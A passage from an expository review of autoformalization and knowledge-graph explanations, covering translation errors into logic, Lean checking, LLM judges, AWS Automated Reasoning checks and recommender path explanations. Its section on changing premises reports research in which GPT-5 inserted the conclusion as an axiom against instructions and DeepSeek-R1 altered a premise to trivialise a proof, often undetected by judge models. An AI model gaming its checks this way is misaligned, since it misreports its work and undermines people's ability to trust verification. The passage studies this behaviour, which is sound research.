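If engineers did understand the car this way, the symbols would be only part of the reason. The rule explains why "pedestrian" leads to "stop". The confusion table and the circuit study explain whether "pedestrian" means pedestrian, and researchers could apply the same methods to a network with no rules. The symbolic component narrows the question, because researchers can ask what activates one named output instead of everything that might influence a decision to stop. That could make the study much easier when the front end is small, but with a vision-language model, researchers would still have to study a network with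 billions of weights.

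## Errors in translating natural language into logic

When a hybrid system works on text, its front end is usually a language model, which often has to write the rules as well as the symbols, whereas engineers wrote the car's stop rule. In autoformalization, the model writes every premise as a formula, and a solver or proof checker then works out what follows from the formulas.

Suppose a text says that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice, and the question is whether the cat is nice. The model might translate this as Blue(cat) and ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then". Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, can then confirm that Nice(cat) follows. But if the model had mistakenly written ∀x Nice(x), "everything is nice", Lean would also have accepted a proof of Nice(cat). Lean checks only that the conclusion follows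 from the formulas, and it can't detect the mistranslation because the English sentences are not part of its input.

### One sentence, three formulas

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, show how much a translator has to decide even for the sentence "Every student passed some exam". They give three formulas (∃y means "there is a y" and ∧ means "and"):

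| How the formula treats passing | Formula |
|---|---|
| As a relation between a student and an exam | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) |
| As a single property of a student | ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) |
| As having a good enough grade | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) |

All three formulas are acceptable, but they support different conclusions. Suppose we then read that anyone who passed the logic exam gets a certificate. The single-property formula can't be used with this rule, because no exam appears in it. If grades come up later, only the formula with grades will work.

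The English sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that there is one exam that every student passed, and none of these formulas has that meaning. The translator would have to put ∃y before ∀x to express it.

Brunello and colleagues argue that a formula represents a sentence only relative to an *ontology*, which has three parts. The *signature* lists the symbols and how many things each applies to (one for Student, two for Passed). The *labelling* gives each symbol's meaning in ordinary language, such as "x passed y" for Passed(x, y). The *theory* contains background facts, such as that nothing is both a student and an exam. Most systems output only the formula, from which a reader can work out the signature but not the labelling.

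Replacing the names in the Passed formula with single letters shows why. The formula becomes ∀x (P(x) → ∃y (Q(y) ∧ R(x, y))). As with the car's stop rule, the new names make no difference to a solver, but the formula could now just as well mean that every dog has some flea. The original names gave the reader a strong hint about the formula's meaning, but Brunello and colleagues point out that such hints are not the meaning itself.

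Even names taken from the text can mislead, because a solver treats similar names as unrelated. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, give the example of "like" and "likes", which a solver processes as two separate predicates. A person may miss the difference and wonder why the system cannot reach an obvious conclusion. On one dataset, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters gave the same concept two or more names in 8% of its attempts.

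### How a translation goes wrong

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort errors into mistranslations, fabrications, omissions and contradictions. The table illustrates them with a text that has two premises, "Every student works" and "Anna is a student" (¬ means "not"):

| Error | What the model writes | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Student(x) ∧ Works(x)) | Everything is a student and works |
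| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Student(x) ∧ Works(x)) | At least one student works |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (Works(x) → Student(x)) | Everyone who works is a student |
| Dropped condition | ∀x Works(x) | Everything works |
| Dropped premise | Nothing about Anna | It no longer follows that Anna works |
| Invented axiom | Student(Ben) | Ben is a student, which the text never says |
| Contradiction | Student(Anna) and ¬Student(Anna) | Anything at all follows |

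In the last row, one axiom is that Anna is a student. It follows that Anna is a student or the moon is made of cheese. The other axiom is that Anna is not a student, so the moon must be made of cheese. Each step is valid, and Lean would accept the proof.

Even a faithful translation can let a system prove contradictory conclusions if the original text contradicts itself. FOLIO is a dataset of short stories whose premises experts translated into logic. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise, but according to the next he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A model that translates both premises faithfully can prove any conclusion about James and also its opposite.

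Errors can be hard to see in mathematics too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In the correct version, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. The second version swaps the quantifiers, so that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The third omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. All three pass Lean's check that a statement is well formed.

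Some formulas look right but compute something else. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *FormalRx* that 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative.

A model can also translate an invalid reasoning step into a valid formula, an error that *FaithformBench* (2026) calls *silent correction*. This would defeat the purpose of a system meant to find mistakes in someone's reasoning, because the checker would approve a step the person never took.

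The mistakes are fairly repetitive, which makes them easier to find. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) analysed 6,106 pairs of correct and incorrect formulas in propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. Just 21 kinds of correction accounted for 66% of the pairs. The small model that Yu and colleagues tested also repeated certain mistakes, but which ones depended on the dataset. On one dataset it wrote "either … or, but not both" as a plain "or" in 31% of attempts, and on another it left out "for every" in 29%.

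### Changing the premises to get a proof

If the same model writes the formulas and the proof, it could make a hard proof easy by changing the formulas. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*. An error, intentional or not, counts as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not.

They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar dataset called Multi-LogiEval. Each problem asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises. The models ran through the problems three times in each of several conditions. In the single-pass conditions, a model wrote the formulas and the proof together:

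- In the *baseline* condition, the model could choose its answer.
- In the *directed* condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure, once for "true" and once for "false". If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the two proofs can succeed.
- The *nudged* condition was the same, except that the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of an honest failure.

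Lean accepted 87–99% of the outputs, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the baseline condition, 94–98% of the models' "true" and "false" answers were right. When asked to prove something that did not follow, the models mostly reported failure. On FOLIO, each model proved both "true" and "false" for 7 to 11 problems per condition. Most of these problems had contradictory premises, like the story about James, and excluding them left 0 to 4.

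Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the formulas behind 124 wrong answers and found 77% of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should not give a wrong answer, so either the dataset's own answer or premises were at fault in these cases, or the judge overlooked some errors. The hint raised the share of wrong answers with unfaithful formulas from 16% to 35%, but these percentages represent only 12 and 17 cases.

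In the *two-stage* condition, the model first wrote only the formulas. It then received them back with an instruction not to change them, and wrote the proof. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 runs that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. The proof then takes one step and explains nothing, much like the programs Amonkar and colleagues found that only printed an answer. In other runs, GPT-5 added common-sense facts (17), invented facts (13) or contradictions (12). It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed.

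A simple program can detect these additions by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1 altered its axioms in only two runs. Its errors came in the first stage, when there was no earlier version to compare the axioms with.

In one FOLIO problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion requires a rule that links medals won in a place to the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" despite having a proof. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning text included the remark that this reading would "make the theorem trivial". It answered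 "true", which the dataset counts as correct, so DeepSeek-R1 gets credit despite its unfaithful translation, while GPT-5's more honest answer is marked wrong.

The judge missed DeepSeek-R1's change to the premise. In another problem, it missed that the model had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 6 errors it had overlooked and some false alarms.

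Separating the two stages did not prevent unfaithful translations. It probably caused some, because a model that found a gap in its formulas during the second stage had no legitimate way to go back and fix it. The share of "true" and "false" answers that were right fell to 70–91%. Kim and colleagues found gaming to be rare in a single pass, but they mainly examined runs with wrong answers or proofs in both directions, so they could easily have missed bad translations that led to the right answer.

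### Newer models

Models have become much better at translating mathematics since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which both date from 2025. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *StepFun-Formalizer* that their specialised model set a record by matching human-written formulas on 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another. The test was strict because a simple automatic proof search had to show that the two formulas were equivalent.

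*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well several generations of models translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, 21% of GPT-5.2's own single-attempt translations passed, compared with 83% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of 54 translations from the two newer models, all of which had compiled but failed the test, found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it reviewed some of its own work. But the judge was at least inconsistent, because it gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

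In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean and search tools, so it could keep revising its statements until Lean stopped reporting errors. It produced 198 statements that compiled, or 87% of the total, but the two judge models accepted only 58% of the total as faithful. Human reviewers looked at the 67 statements that compiled but failed the faithfulness check and confirmed errors in 54. Nearly half of the additional statements that compiled because of Lean's feedback did not meet the standard for faithfulness.

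*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) detects mistranslations without relying on a judge. If a problem has exactly one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated. The true error rate could be higher because many mistranslations still allow only one answer.

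These low error rates are encouraging for mathematics, where Lean's library already defines most of the concepts. For a story or a statute, the model has to invent the predicates and write all the axioms itself, so its error rates may be higher.

### Translating back and comparing

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with no correct formulas for comparison. A language model turned each rule into a formula, turned the formula back into English, and then turned that English into a second formula without seeing the first. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they were not, a language model decided which of the three steps had gone wrong, and the system repaired that step and tried again, up to three times.

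| Rules | Translator | Formulas match at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 91% |
| Hunting and fishing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | (same) |
| Hunting and fishing | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 95% |

Matching formulas can still both be wrong. Suppose a rule says that drivers must stop for a pedestrian unless a police officer waves them on. If the model leaves the exception out of its first formula, the exception will also be missing from the English version made from that formula and from the second formula made from that English, so the two formulas will match.

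To estimate how often meaning is lost in this way, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all the repair methods combined, it classed the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules with matching formulas and 29% of the others. Because the model is unreliable on legal text, one of the researchers also read 25 rules and their formulas without knowing which had passed. The researcher judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas faithful, but also 8 of the 11 failing ones. The remaining four were mostly right, with one detail wrong.

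The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms. This is plausible because a correct first formula fails the check if the model makes a mistake when translating it back. A pass seems more informative, though it does not prove that the formula is correct.

### Language models as judges

Roundtrip checking leaves the final comparison to a solver. Other methods ask a language model to compare the formula with the text directly, and some also ask it to identify errors. Wang and colleagues trained FormalRx-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to decide whether a Lean statement is faithful, assign any error to one of 28 types, locate the faulty code and correct it. On 7,030 test statements, its F1 score was 0.88 for judging faithfulness and 0.71 for classifying errors. It found the right location in 75% of cases and the right correction in 73%.

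The 0.88 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.86 that a judge would get by calling every statement wrong, because about three quarters of the test statements contain an error. FormalRx-8B also missed 16% of the faulty statements. A language model had planted the errors in this test. On an outside benchmark with naturally occurring errors, FormalRx-8B's verdict score fell to 0.60, while GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, reached 0.74.

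Using a neural network to judge whether a translation is faithful adds a second opaque step, because nobody can read the network's reasons for its verdict. People can still measure how often the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it faithful. The results matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 accepted translations.

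But this kind of measurement goes out of date. GPT-5.2 was a useful judge of translators from its own generation, but most of its objections to newer models' translations were wrong. Gemini, used as a second judge, accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this is not independent confirmation, since different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

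Judges' verdicts can also depend on how the question is posed. In the roundtrip experiments, GPT-5.2 blamed the first step for 84% of the traffic rules it diagnosed when the prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, but for only 9% when the prompt told it to consider all the steps together. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, two judges both approved 17 translations that the two-answer test had flagged. When told that two answers had passed Lean, both reversed their verdicts on all 17.

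Sometimes a judge cannot tell whether a translation is faithful from the formula and the sentence alone. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes translations whose faithfulness depends on definitions elsewhere in the source. It also reports tests in which eight models often failed to identify all the defects in a translation.

The judge's opacity matters less if its output points to a particular line than if it gives only a score such as 0.9, which leaves a reader nothing specific to check. A reader told that ∃ should be ∀ in the third premise can compare that premise with the text without knowing how the judge detected the error.

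### A commercial service

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with an organisation's rules. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models extract formal rules and variables from it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains what happens when an employee then asks the chatbot a question. For example, a full-time employee who has been there for 18 months might ask about parental leave, and the chatbot might reply that the employee is eligible.

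Several language models translate this exchange into isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then checks these values against the rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible, and reports that the answer is valid.

According to the AWS documentation, the solver's step is "mathematically sound", but the translation "may contain errors". The service gives each translation a confidence score, which is the share of the language models that produced equivalent translations. This has the same weakness as the roundtrip check, since the models can make the same mistake. AWS calls the descriptions of the variables the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, if the description of tenureMonths does not mention months, the models may not turn "2 years" into 24.

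A valid result also covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules accept a doctor's note and no variable records whether it is fake, the service might return "valid". It would probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but a company that looks only at the verdict would miss that warning.

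AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". The solver can prove that an answer agrees with the translated rules, but nothing in the system proves that the translation is right.

### Reading the formulas

Defenders of autoformalization can reply that people can inspect a formula line by line, but not a network's weights. In the medal problem, anyone who compares DeepSeek-R1's premise with its conclusion can see that they are the same. This is an advantage over an answer without any working, but how much it helps depends on how often people catch the errors.

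The evidence on this is indirect and not very reassuring. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, agreed on 76–91% of translations, depending on the pair. They disagreed, for example, about whether a translation counts as stating a property if Lean's definitions already imply it. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports errors in 22 of 300 reference problems for translating descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Of 14 problems with faulty specifications, only 3 were caught by both human review and attempts at proof, and each method missed errors that the other caught.

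Experts wrote the formulas in the FOLIO dataset, and its creators used a theorem prover to filter out problems where the formulas gave the wrong answer. Brunello and colleagues report that a later review still found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas in the part researchers use for testing. The prover missed these because a formula can be wrong and still give the right answer.

A check can fail because of faulty human reasoning or errors in the dataset, as well as a faulty translation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 steps of human reasoning that did not follow from the formal premises. The person had reasoned badly in 21 cases, the automatic translation was wrong in 11, and the dataset's formulas were wrong in 7.

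The vocabularies for the Texas rules have close to 200 predicates, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to verify formulas by hand at that scale. AWS tries to make this easier with a report linking each extracted rule to its source sentences, so that an expert on staff policy can review the rules without knowing logic. None of the results above shows how often such an expert would notice a wrong rule.

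These readers may find concrete cases easier to check than formulas. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends testing the extracted rules on scenarios that the service generates. If the translation had dropped the condition about full-time work, one scenario might show a part-time employee with 18 months of service as eligible for parental leave. A personnel manager could reject that without reading a formula, but would still depend on the service to generate a scenario that exposes the error.

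## Knowledge-graph paths as explanations of recommendations

A knowledge graph avoids much of this translation because it already stores its facts as symbols. In the fact "film A, directed by, B", "directed by" usually has its ordinary meaning, so grounding is less of a worry than it was for the car. It is harder to tell whether the facts a person sees influenced the output.

Recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for people, often present such facts as *path explanations*. A path might run from you to film A, which you watched, to its director B, and then to film C, which B also directed. A template turns this into "Film C is recommended because you watched film A, also directed by B". The survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) still presents such paths as a way to make recommendations interpretable.

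The systems discussed below also rely on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a network learns for each user, film and director. To estimate how relevant a film is to a user, a typical system multiplies the film's list by the user's list entry by entry and adds up the results. Nobody can read a reason from those numbers, so it matters where in the process the system uses them.

### Three ways to produce a path

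In one design, a learned policy walks through the graph from the user to an item. PGPR, which Xian and colleagues proposed in 2019, works this way. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality*, describe the steps. At each point in the graph, the system uses embeddings to discard the less promising edges. The policy, which is a neural network, gives each remaining edge a probability, and the system follows several of the most probable ones. After three steps it has a set of paths to films the user has not seen. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

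| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Relevance of the last film |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, film A, director B, film C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| You, film A, actor D, film C | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| You, film E, another viewer, film F | 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The system ranks film C above film F because C has the higher relevance score, even though the path to F is more probable. The path probabilities determine only which of the two paths to C the user sees, in this case the one through the director.

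The explanation is therefore faithful to how the system reached film C, but it does not explain why C outranks F. That ranking depends on the embeddings, which also shape the walk because training rewards the policy for reaching films with high relevance scores.

A language model can also generate the path. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2024) describes PEARLM, a system that treats every user, film, person and relation as a word. It learns from random walks through the graph that start with a user and end at a film the user watched. Given a user, it generates a new path one word at a time, and the last word is the recommended film.

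PEARLM ranks its paths by the average probability of their words, so, unlike in PGPR, the path affects the ranking. But the model can still predict the last word, the film, from the user's identity at the start of the path without using the director in the middle. Researchers could test this by swapping the director and checking whether the film stays the same.

In the remaining design, an embedding model chooses the film and another procedure then looks for a path. *X-KGRank* (2026) ranks films with LightGCN, a neural network that learns from users' past ratings, then searches for the shortest path between the user and the film. If there is none, it looks for a shared genre, and then for a link based on which films the same people rated. If these also fail, it returns a placeholder edge. A language model puts the result into words.

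A knowledge-graph path that a system searches for after choosing a recommendation cannot be a faithful explanation of that choice, even if the facts in the path are true. In *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022) call explanations from separately computed paths "just post-hoc justifications".

### Choosing which path people see

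Several paths often lead to the same film, and designers can choose between them for reasons unrelated to how the system found it. In Balloccu and colleagues' questionnaire, 65% of people preferred an explanation that mentioned something they had watched or used recently. 40% preferred the shared actor or artist to be well known, while 24% preferred a little-known one. 70% wanted many different kinds of path across a whole list of recommendations.

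The researchers therefore re-ranked the recommendations with this score:

(1 − α) × relevance + α × path quality

Path quality can be recency, popularity or diversity, and α sets how much it counts. Suppose α is 0.2 and the quality is recency, on a scale from 0 to 1. If you watched film A years ago (0.1) and film E yesterday (1.0), film C scores 0.66 and film F scores 0.68, so F moves to the top. The explanation "Because you watched film E" is now more accurate than before, since watching E yesterday did raise F's position, but it omits the timing, which moved F ahead of C.

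On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, re-ranking combined with a similar change to training raised the average recency from 0.43 to 0.92. Accuracy stayed at 0.33 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. The explanations became more repetitive, with ten of them mentioning about 4.6 different films instead of 8. When the researchers optimised for diversity instead, the number of kinds of path in a list of ten rose from about 1.3 to 5.6, and accuracy fell only to 0.32. If designers can change the stated reasons this much with almost no loss of accuracy, the path a user sees is only one of many that the system could have shown instead.

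*PAGSL* (2026), which recommends scholars to one another, removes highly connected nodes from the graph before it selects a path. The explanation then runs through "Internet of Things" or "Automation" instead of a general field such as "Statistics". This explanation tells the reader more, but it omits any contribution the general fields made to the recommendation.

Shortening explanations can have a similar effect. In an example from Pla Karidi and Pitoura's *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders* (2024), one user receives three films by Theo Angelopoulos, with three paths that have 13 edges in total. The path to *Eternity and a Day* runs through *Landscape in the Mist*, another user, *The Travelling Players* and the genre "drama". An algorithm merges the paths into a 6-edge summary that links all the films through *Ulysses' Gaze*, the director and "drama". The summary is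 much easier to read, but it omits *Landscape in the Mist* and gives a different route to *Eternity and a Day* from the one in the original explanation.

### Weights on many paths

Some recommenders feed many paths into a neural network at once. The network learns an *attention weight* for each path, which controls how much that path contributes to a later calculation. The system then shows the user the paths with the highest weights.

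Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, took a recommender that assigns attention weights to knowledge-graph paths, trained it ten times, and tracked the weights of 100 paths. Only 16% of the weights stayed roughly the same. The weights could still be faithful, because each trained network might use different paths. But when the researchers added an irrelevant path, such as one from a distant user, the attention weights did not distinguish it from the others.

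One proposed method disturbs each path slightly and measures how far the recommendation score falls. This tests what influenced the score more directly than attention weights do. To compare ways of selecting paths, researchers gave the recommender only the selected paths and checked how closely it reproduced its original score. On car products, paths with high attention weights did no better than randomly chosen ones, with mean squared errors of 0.66 and 0.63. Paths selected by disturbing them had an error of 0.001. Attention did much better on films, at 0.05 against 0.49 for random paths, so its reliability varies a lot between datasets. The successful selections contained about 10 to 40 paths on average, far more than a one-sentence explanation can include.

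### Altering every edge in the graph

If a system relies on the facts in a graph, its performance should suffer when those facts become false. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this on recommendation and on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and then altered every edge in one of five ways:

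- They swapped the relation labels of randomly chosen edges.
- They replaced each label with the least plausible one available.
- They rewired each edge to a different entity.
- They deleted all but ten edges.
- They trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose labels that made the facts implausible but kept the model's performance high.

The recommendation experiments used music data from Last.FM and film data from MovieLens, with only part of the usual training data because knowledge graphs are supposed to help most when data are scarce. The table shows AUC as a percentage. AUC is the chance that a model scores an item the user chose above one the user did not choose, so random guessing would give 50%.

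| Graph | KGCN, Last.FM | RippleNet, Last.FM | KGCN, MovieLens | RippleNet, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Labels swapped | 55.98 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Least plausible labels | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Labels chosen by the agent | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |
| Edges rewired | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
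| All but ten edges deleted | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |

False labels made almost no difference. With the agent's labels, RippleNet's AUC on MovieLens fell only from 97.46 to 97.25, although a separate model's average estimate of how likely the facts were to be true fell from 0.96 to 0.27. Rewiring the graph hurt RippleNet but barely affected KGCN. RippleNet therefore used information about which things were connected, but hardly any about how they were connected. A path that reads "directed by B" overstates what RippleNet took from the graph, and "connected with B" would be closer.

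The question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as "child, at location, classroom". These are their percentages of correct answers:

| Graph | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Labels swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
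| Least plausible labels | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Labels chosen by the agent | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Edges rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN kept nearly all its advantage over a model without a graph, even with only ten edges left. It still scored 66.4% when the researchers replaced the graph's contribution with zeros. Most of the gain from 62% to 68% must therefore have come from something other than the facts in the graph. On CommonsenseQA, however, the simple alterations removed the graph's entire benefit, so both models did depend on its contents there. The agent's labels preserved about half the benefit, but the agent had searched for labels that would preserve it, so this does not show that a model would tolerate ordinary errors.

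Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's paths for 30 questions from each question-answering dataset that the model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. Paths from the agent's graph scored about the same, except that they scored 0.20 for making sense on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly. They rated a path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, which probably lowered the relevance scores. They did not rate any recommendation paths.

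Because these models had learned from the original graph, their weights might still have contained some of its facts after the graph was altered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, avoided this problem by training recommenders on the changed graphs. They tested ten recommenders on four datasets and replaced each knowledge graph with a bare record of which users had chosen which items. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 40 combinations of recommender and dataset. Without the facts, RippleNet did worse on the film and music datasets but better on both book datasets. When the researchers made a growing share of the facts false, only KGIN became steadily less accurate on all four datasets.

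These results concern average accuracy, and a recommender could use a fact in a particular case without becoming more accurate overall. But they mean that a recommender's good performance is no evidence that it uses the facts in its explanations.

### Guarantees of faithfulness

A language model that writes paths can invent edges, such as one saying that Johnny Depp starred in *Interstellar*. Balloccu and colleagues prevent this by checking the graph before each new word. Any word that would create a non-existent edge gets a probability of zero. They call a path faithful if all its edges exist in the graph, and compare PEARLM with an earlier model, PLM:

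| System | Accuracy (NDCG), films | Faithful paths, films | Accuracy (NDCG), music | Faithful paths, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 0.27 | 6% | 0.28 | 10% |
| PLM with the restriction | 0.27 | 100% | 0.28 | 100% |
| PEARLM without the restriction | 0.45 | 11% | 0.60 | 14% |
| PEARLM | 0.44 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

This restriction is useful because it guarantees that users never see an invented fact, but it doesn't guarantee that the fact they see was the reason for the recommendation. Without the restriction, about nine in ten of PEARLM's film paths contained at least one false edge, yet its recommendations were slightly more accurate. The recommendations therefore seem unlikely to depend much on whether the stated facts were correct.

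Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, use "faithful" in another sense. They want explanations to reflect the model's reasoning and also to be consistent with the user's past behaviour, but their tests measure only the consistency. Their system, LOGER, finds rules in the graph and learns a weight for each. It then calculates how important each rule is for a particular user:

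importance = rule's weight × number of times it fits the user's purchases ÷ total for all rules

Suppose the rule "same brand" has a weight of 2 and fits 30 times, and "bought by a similar customer" has a weight of 1 and fits 70 times. Their importance scores are 2 × 30/100 = 0.6 and 1 × 70/100 = 0.7. LOGER restricts its explanations to paths that follow the user's highest-scoring rules.

To test consistency, the researchers compared the mix of rules in 50 users' purchase histories with the mix in their explanations, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. For mobile phone products, LOGER scored 0.47, KGAT 0.53 and PGPR 0.56. For groceries, they scored 0.34, 0.39 and 0.42. Twenty people also ranked the three systems' paths by consistency with past purchases, and LOGER came first on average.

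A program could get a perfect score on this measure by copying the mix of rules from a user's history, without using the recommender at all. In LOGER, the rules do affect the ranking, which adds an embedding score to 0.3 times a rule score. But the rule score uses the general weights, not the user's personal ones, and a separate neural network produces the paths. The path a customer sees can therefore match their habits even if it isn't the reason the product reached the top of the list.

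### Whether paths help people judge recommendations

Before they built PEARLM, Balloccu and colleagues showed film recommendations to 164 people, each with a randomly generated viewing history. Some explanations were accurate paths that the researchers had written by hand, and others were false paths from PLM. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3, from participants who had no warning about errors:

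| Explanation | Transparency | Trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched film A" | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| "A similar user also watched film A" | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Accurate path | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| False path | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.31 |

Participants liked accurate paths best, but they also found false paths more transparent than a statement that they had watched film A. Only 23% spotted the errors. Participants who were warned did worse, with 13% correctly identifying errors in false paths and 22% reporting errors in accurate ones.

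Participants could not judge whether a film would suit them because the viewing histories were not their own. A direct test would compare how much people expect to enjoy a film after reading an explanation with how they rate it after watching it.

Newer studies also rely heavily on people's reports of their own understanding, and they test written explanations rather than graph paths. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had 234 people rate explanations from language models on scales such as transparency and perceived understanding. *From latent factors to language* (2025) and *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) asked whether an explanation helped people understand the recommendation. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared one-sided with two-sided explanations and told participants to judge the style and clarity of the text,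 not the film.

According to *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), most research on explainable recommendation focuses on qualities such as persuasiveness, clarity and satisfaction, and much less of it examines whether explanations match the recommender's actual decision process.

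## Knowledge-graph paths as explanations of language models' answers

Language models also use knowledge graphs to answer questions, and many of these systems show the user a path of facts along with the answer. Unlike a film recommender, a language model may have learned the answer before it is given the graph. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" A graph can supply the path from Paris to France to the euro, but most models learned the same facts in training. If a model answers "euro", nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the path influenced it.

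### Queries, prompts and agents

In the design closest to a logic engine, the model translates the question into a formal query, and a database program runs the query on the graph. For the Paris question, the query retrieves every x such that Paris is the capital of some country y and y has the currency x. The answer comes from the database, so the query explains it faithfully. The model could skip a step by remembering the country and writing a query about France directly, but the query would show this. The query may still misrepresent the question, much as a formula can misrepresent a sentence.

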